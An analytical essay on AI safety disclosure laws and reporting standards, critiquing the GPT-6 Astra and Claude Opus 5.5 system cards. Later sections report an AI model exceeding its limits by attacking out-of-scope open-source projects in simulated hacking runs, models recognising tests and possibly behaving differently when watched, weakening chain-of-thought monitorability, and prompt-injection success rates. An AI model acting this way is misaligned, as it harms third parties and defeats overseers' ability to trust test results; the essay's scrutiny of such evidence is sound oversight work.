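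Companies also object to following different laws in each state, though so far the laws conflict little. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three state laws very similar apart from the audits, and calls them "an emerging de facto national standard". A developer could probably write one launch report for all three, but it would still deal with a different authority in each state. New York's power to write further rules could also make the requirements diverge.

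A federal law could replace all three state laws. SB 53 includes a provision that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't override a state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025), and Illinois passed its law afterwards.

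In September 2026, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. The accord is not legally binding, so it doesn't replace the state laws or add to them.

Critics who find the duties too weak can point to amendments to California's SB 53. These cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made assessments of internal use confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis. Legislators also dropped a requirement for annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Illinois now plans to start audits two years earlier, so there may be too few qualified auditors.

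SB 53's low fine may matter less than the freedom it gives companies to write their own rules. Because the law punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks, a company that promises little is safer than one that promises a lot and occasionally falls short, so its lawyers have a reason to make the framework vague. Public criticism discourages this, since anyone can read a published framework and compare it with a competitor's.

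Illinois's audits will help most where a company has made clear promises that outsiders can't check, such as which safeguards would be running on launch day. But the audits happen only once a year. Google replaced the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro after 42 days, and at that pace a company would release eight or nine versions between audits.

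## What a good disclosure contains: proposed standards applied to two system cards

Even where the law requires a report, developers mostly decide how much detail to give the public about each test. Researchers and an industry group have proposed fuller standards that developers could adopt voluntarily.

### Proposals for better reporting

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of test results that developers would publish wherever people find a model, such as its download page or API dashboard. An EvalCard lists the languages and types of input and output that the developer tested. Each benchmark has a row listing the ability it is meant to measure, the metric, the score with a plain prompt, and the score with any other prompting method. Safety tests have similar rows.

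In the sample card for OLMo 2, a small open model, six of the nine capability scores come only from prompts that included worked examples. The column for plain prompts is blank in those rows, so readers can see that a simple comparison is missing. But the developer still chooses the benchmarks, and the format has no set place for error margins, harness or cost.

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, are more concerned with the circumstances of a test. They want developers and outside testers to report six kinds of context, and to explain the reasons, assumptions and limitations behind their choices. This could be a section of an ordinary system card. They scored 20 reports on leading models, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive):

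| Context | What to report | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Testers' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | Scope and purpose of the test, and when its result goes out of date | 1.25 |
| How | Procedure, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access | Type of access to the model, time and computing power | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the developer chose the testers, and who paid them | 0.15 |
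| Review | Independent review, corrections, a summary for non-specialists | 1.10 |

Seventeen of the 20 reports contained nothing about how the testers were chosen or paid, and 13 contained nothing about their access. The scores measure how fully a report describes a test, so a report could get full marks on review by disclosing that there had been no review and explaining why. Disclosure also varied within companies, with four Google DeepMind documents receiving average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

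STREAM, another proposal from 2025, is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological danger. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group, and its *Issue Brief* collects member companies' advice on safety tests in general. The brief recommends trying several wordings of each prompt, testing the finished product as well as the model inside it, and considering how much a model adds to what people can already do. If novices answer 40% of a set of dangerous questions with a search engine and 45% with a model, the model has added only 5 percentage points.

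The newest proposal deals with a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers have other models monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, published in 2026, asks developers to report four indicators of whether this monitoring works. Roughly, naturalness is whether the text is in ordinary language, and faithfulness is whether it reflects what led to the answer. Detection is how often the monitor catches misbehaviour, and uplift is how much the chain of thought helps it do so. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported all four, but each indicator had been reported by at least one leading developer, so it is hard to argue that any of them is impossible to publish.

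### A short checklist

Together with the disputes over Llama 4, SWE-bench and ARC-AGI-3, these proposals suggest nine things to look for in a report:

1. The version tested, and whether customers get the same one with the same safeguards.
2. The harness, the number of attempts and the cost.
3. The number of tasks and the margin of error.
4. How the developer checked for contamination.
5. How well people did on the same test, and which people.
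6. Who ran the test, what access they had, who paid them, and whether the developer could edit their report.
7. Which results the developer left out, and why.
8. How the developer got from the results to its judgement of the risk.
9. What would change that judgement.

Suppose a company announces that its model scored 85% on 500 coding tasks, while its closest rival scored 83%. The 95% margin of error on the company's score is about 3 percentage points either way. If the rival was tested on a separate sample of 500 tasks, the margin on the difference between the scores is about 4.5 points, so the two-point lead is weak evidence that the company's model is better.

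When both models attempt the same tasks, as they usually do, the margin of error depends on how many tasks only one of them solved. If the new model alone solved 35 and the rival alone solved 25, the lead of ten tasks has a margin of about 15 (1.96 × √60) and could be luck. If the new model alone solved 12 and the rival alone solved 2, the same lead has a margin of about 7 (1.96 × √14) and is probably real.

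A full disclosure for the inconclusive case, with invented details, could look like this:

> The version we released on 3 March solved 425 of 500 coding tasks (85%, with a 95% margin of 3 points). It had one attempt per task at high effort, with a command line but no web access, in a harness we have published. The run cost $1,900. The closest rival solved 415 tasks in the same harness. Our model alone solved 35 tasks and the rival alone solved 25, so we do not claim a lead. We found 12 of the tasks in our training data. Our model solved all 12, and without them its score is 84.6%. Four experienced engineers, who had two hours per task, solved 78 of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Our staff ran the test. We also paid an outside firm and gave it a week of API access. It repeated 100 tasks and got 84%. On a second coding benchmark, this model scored three points below our previous one. We judge that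 the model cannot yet do an engineer's job unsupervised, because no task represents more than a day's work. We would reconsider if it completed half of our week-long projects without help.

This fits in one paragraph, although collecting the figures would take much longer than writing them down.

### Two cards from September 2026: versions and test conditions

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a web page with numbered sections, first published on 3 September. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, opens with an executive summary. Many readers will read no further, so it matters how much they can learn from the summary alone.

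OpenAI keeps a dated change log at the top of its card. On 22 September, it corrected Astra's scores on the health benchmark HealthBench because it had set up the test wrongly. Keeping a log is good practice, though neither this entry nor the note beside the table gives the original scores. OpenAI is vaguer about the version that outsiders tested. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, tested a "near-final, representative version" (section 8.8.1), and OpenAI doesn't explain there how that version differed from the final one.

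Both companies ran important safety tests without the safeguards in their products (OpenAI, sections 4.1.1 and 5.1; Anthropic, page 3). This is the right way to find out what a model might do if those safeguards fail, but it can confuse buyers. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 equals or beats Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card (page 2). But Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that most cybersecurity requests to Opus 5.5 go to an older model, Opus 4.8. A customer who chose Opus 5.5 for its cyber results would therefore usually get cybersecurity answers from the older model.

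OpenAI's section 5.2 shows why the number of attempts matters. The security firm Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in web pages or files could make Astra do something harmful. Within 15 attempts, the attacks succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If all cases were equally difficult, Astra's failure rate on a single attempt would be about 0.6% (1 − 0.915^(1/15)). A company could truthfully advertise either figure for Astra, but the 15-attempt figure is more relevant to someone facing a persistent attacker.

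The scoring of HealthBench Professional, a version of the test for clinicians' questions, is also easy to check. Long answers tend to earn more points, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 (section 6.1). Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2 before the deduction:

68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) / 500 = 64.7

OpenAI reports the 64.7 with the unadjusted score beside it. A reader who thinks the penalty is too harsh can change it and recalculate.

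### Uncertainty, contamination and human baselines

OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals (section 5.1.1). Elsewhere, readers can work out the uncertainty from the counts. In section 8.6, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had each model take the next turn. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, the true reduction could be from about 30% to 69%, because there were so few flags. Anthropic notes on page 3 that Opus 5.5's election-integrity results were slightly lower than its predecessor's but within the margin of error.

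The way OpenAI chose the questions favours Astra in some comparisons. In section 7.1, OpenAI used conversations in which people had reported factual errors by earlier models, and counted how often each model repeated the same error. A new model would probably do better on this count even if it were no more accurate overall, because it would make different mistakes. The jailbreak tests also use attacks designed to beat earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this lowers the older models' scores, so readers can allow for it.

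OpenAI says that one biology test is uncontaminated because nobody has published it (section 10.1.1.1.3). But a developer can still use private questions to choose between versions of a model, as OpenAI could have done with FrontierMath. OpenAI built two of its alignment tests after it had finished training Astra, which is more reassuring (sections 8.2.1 and 8.2.2). The UK AI Security Institute warns in section 9.3 that contamination may have inflated its estimate of the mathematics Astra can do without writing out its reasoning.

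OpenAI is strongest on human baselines. For three biology tests, it explains where the comparison with people comes from:

| Test | Questions | Human comparison | Astra | Astra if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31%, about the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Laboratory protocols | 108 | 54%, the 80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
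| Practical laboratory knowledge | 60 | 80%, from the experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |

Astra passes the expert threshold on the last test only because OpenAI counts 16 refused or incomplete answers as correct. This is a precaution, because someone might get around the refusals. On the protocols test, Astra's adjusted score of 45.4% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it isn't clearly below the scientists' 54%. The scientists' score is also uncertain, because it comes from only 19 people. The 80% consensus baseline isn't comparable with a baseline set at a percentile of individual scores, because a group's most common answer is usually better than one member's. A shared standard for biological tests could require developers to use the same kind of baseline.

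### Who ran the tests, and which results are missing

The Opus 5.5 card is unusually clear about one outside tester. In a summary reprinted from the card, METR (2026) states that it was unpaid, had API access over ten business days and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final wording. Almost none of the reports that Staufer and colleagues scored contained this kind of information.

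METR also says that it looked for evidence on whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research, but did not try to verify whether the model stayed below any threshold in Anthropic's policies. In the executive summary (page 2), Anthropic writes that external testing was "consistent with" its own conclusion about AI research. Someone who read only that sentence could wrongly think that external testers had checked whether the model stayed below the threshold.

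OpenAI is candid about how little time its testers had. Apollo had three days and could read Astra's chain of thought on only two of them. The UK institute could not complete some of its planned tests of monitoring (section 9.3). OpenAI doesn't mention in the sections on these two testers whether it paid them.

OpenAI also explains several results that it dropped or plans to drop. It stopped reporting two tests of hidden instructions because recent models score too well on them (section 5.2), and it reported two biology tests a final time before retiring them (section 10.1.1). On 9 September, "to reduce confusion", it removed a chart comparing how often models reason about being graded, and it recorded the removal. An archived version with the old chart would have let readers judge whether it was confusing.

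Anthropic published some results that were unfavourable to Claude Opus 5.5. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did better on two of the launch benchmarks, one on business automation and one on scientific tasks.

### From test results to a judgement of risk

OpenAI's reasoning about biological risk is easy to follow (section 10.1.1). OpenAI assumes that a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, uses four tests of that skill, and finds Astra above the threshold on three, so as a precaution it treats the model as "High" risk. It adds that studies of people doing laboratory work with AI could change this conclusion. Someone who disagrees can point to the step they reject, for example by arguing that obtaining materials is a bigger obstacle than skill.

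The argument about monitoring in section 9 is weaker. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought reveals misbehaviour less often than Sol's did. Its measure, g-mean², multiplies the share of bad behaviour a monitor catches by the share of innocent behaviour it clears. A monitor with rates of 90% and 80% would score 0.72, and one that flagged everything would score zero. OpenAI reports results for monitors that see only the chain of thought, only the actions, or both, which covers much of what the four proposed indicators require. It promises not to accept a further decline "beyond a limit", but does not specify the limit in that section.

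OpenAI released Astra despite this decline because its tests showed that the model respects restrictions better than Sol. Those tests are less convincing if Astra behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. At the highest effort setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI partly addressed the problem by excluding replayed tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But a model can recognise a test without writing this down, and Astra often writes very little.

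Anthropic gives a more definite criterion for AI research, which is a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. Its internal measures do not show one (page 2). The numerical threshold makes the judgement easier to challenge, although AI's contribution is hard to separate from that of more staff or computing power. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its argument about misaligned models as eight numbered claims. It also lists limitations (pages 67–68), including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

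Anthropic concludes that Opus 5.5 has not reached its level for novel chemical and biological threats, because the model's weaknesses limit how far it can "substitute for scarce human expertise" (page 2). That wording reflects an earlier change to the level's definition. The blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the level previously covered models that could significantly help attackers, and that the new definition is harder to meet. Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in the Opus 4.8 card. The narrower definition may be reasonable, but readers comparing a result with an older one need to know that the standard has changed. Calling the change a clarification hides this, as it could in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

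### Evidence of usefulness

Among OpenAI's health and safety results, HealthBench Professional comes closest to measuring usefulness, because it uses clinicians' questions and penalises unnecessary length. But it grades answers, so it doesn't show whether clinicians saved time or made better decisions.

Anthropic relied more on customers' experiences. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a tester who moved 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day, which Anthropic says would have taken a team weeks. Help Net Security quotes a Deloitte Consulting executive as saying that the model caught 72% of known bugs in code reviews at its lowest effort setting, while Opus 5 caught 56% at high effort and raised more false alarms. A developer at the software company Clio said the output of an 18-hour unattended job needed little reworking.

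These accounts address the right question, especially the ones that mention false alarms and corrections. But disappointed testers are less likely to appear in a launch announcement. The Deloitte figures would be stronger if they included the number of bugs and false alarms, and the account of the 680,000-line migration would be stronger if it included the hours people spent checking the work. Anthropic could also report how many early testers it had and what share of them switched to the new model.

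According to Mynavi News, Anthropic told customers that small benchmark gaps no longer reliably reflect differences in real use, and that Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 differ less in practice than on benchmarks. Opus 5.5 had scored 66.4% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 55.8% for Fable 5.1, so Anthropic was playing down its new model's lead. It may also have wanted customers to keep buying Fable.

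### Reasons to withhold information

The Frontier Model Forum gives several reasons for not publishing everything about a safety test. Details could help someone cause harm or help a developer game the test, and published questions can end up in training data. The law may also protect some information, such as trade secrets.

Publishing a test's questions and answers is usually more dangerous than publishing the facts on the checklist. OpenAI did not print its biology questions, but it published its scores, the number of questions and the results of the 19 scientists who took the test, details that would be of little use to a bad actor.

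To discourage gaming, the Forum suggests publishing some of the questions and keeping the rest hidden. Outsiders can then judge the quality of the test, and a developer can compare a model's scores on the two parts. Suppose a model scores 90% on 250 public questions and 80% on 250 equally difficult hidden ones. The 10-point gap is about three times its standard error of 3.2 points, so the model has probably learned from the public questions.

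Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the harness and the cost of a run can be commercially valuable. Staufer and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive parts and describing testers' backgrounds anonymously where privacy is a concern. California already requires developers to explain redactions in their reports, and Anthropic's August risk report has a section on the scope of its redactions (page 15). Companies can also give regulators the details in confidence, as they do in the EU.

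Outside reviewers can also examine evidence the public can't see. Their judgement is only as reliable as their access and independence allow, so a company should publish the terms of the review even when it withholds the evidence. If the company may edit the reviewer's report, it should let the reviewer state whether the edits changed any conclusions, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Do long cards hide what matters?

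Dhar and colleagues argue that system cards such as the one for GPT-4o are so long and complex that the people who need them make little use of them. A developer can also comply with a disclosure rule while burying an unwelcome result among hundreds of harmless ones. But thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, calls OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's "giant doorstops". Specialists need the details, and a shorter card would give them less to check.

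A good summary can serve other readers without shortening the card. OpenAI published *Safety overview* (2026) as a separate page on launch day, and the full card opens with a seven-point overview. The seven-point overview includes some bad news, such as the decline in monitoring, but omits the most worrying outside result. The UK institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which the internet appeared to be accessible by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions such as attacking open-source projects that were not part of the exercise (section 8.8). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

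These were simulations, and the institute could not tell how much Astra's behavior was due to suspecting this. The overview could have added a sentence about that uncertainty. Instead, readers who stop at the overview learn that Astra is "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries" than Sol. Anthropic's executive summary does better in this respect, disclosing that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested as agents (page 3).

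Developers could let each outside tester choose one finding for the summary. Developers would still write the rest, but they could no longer keep a tester's most important result out of the part most people read.
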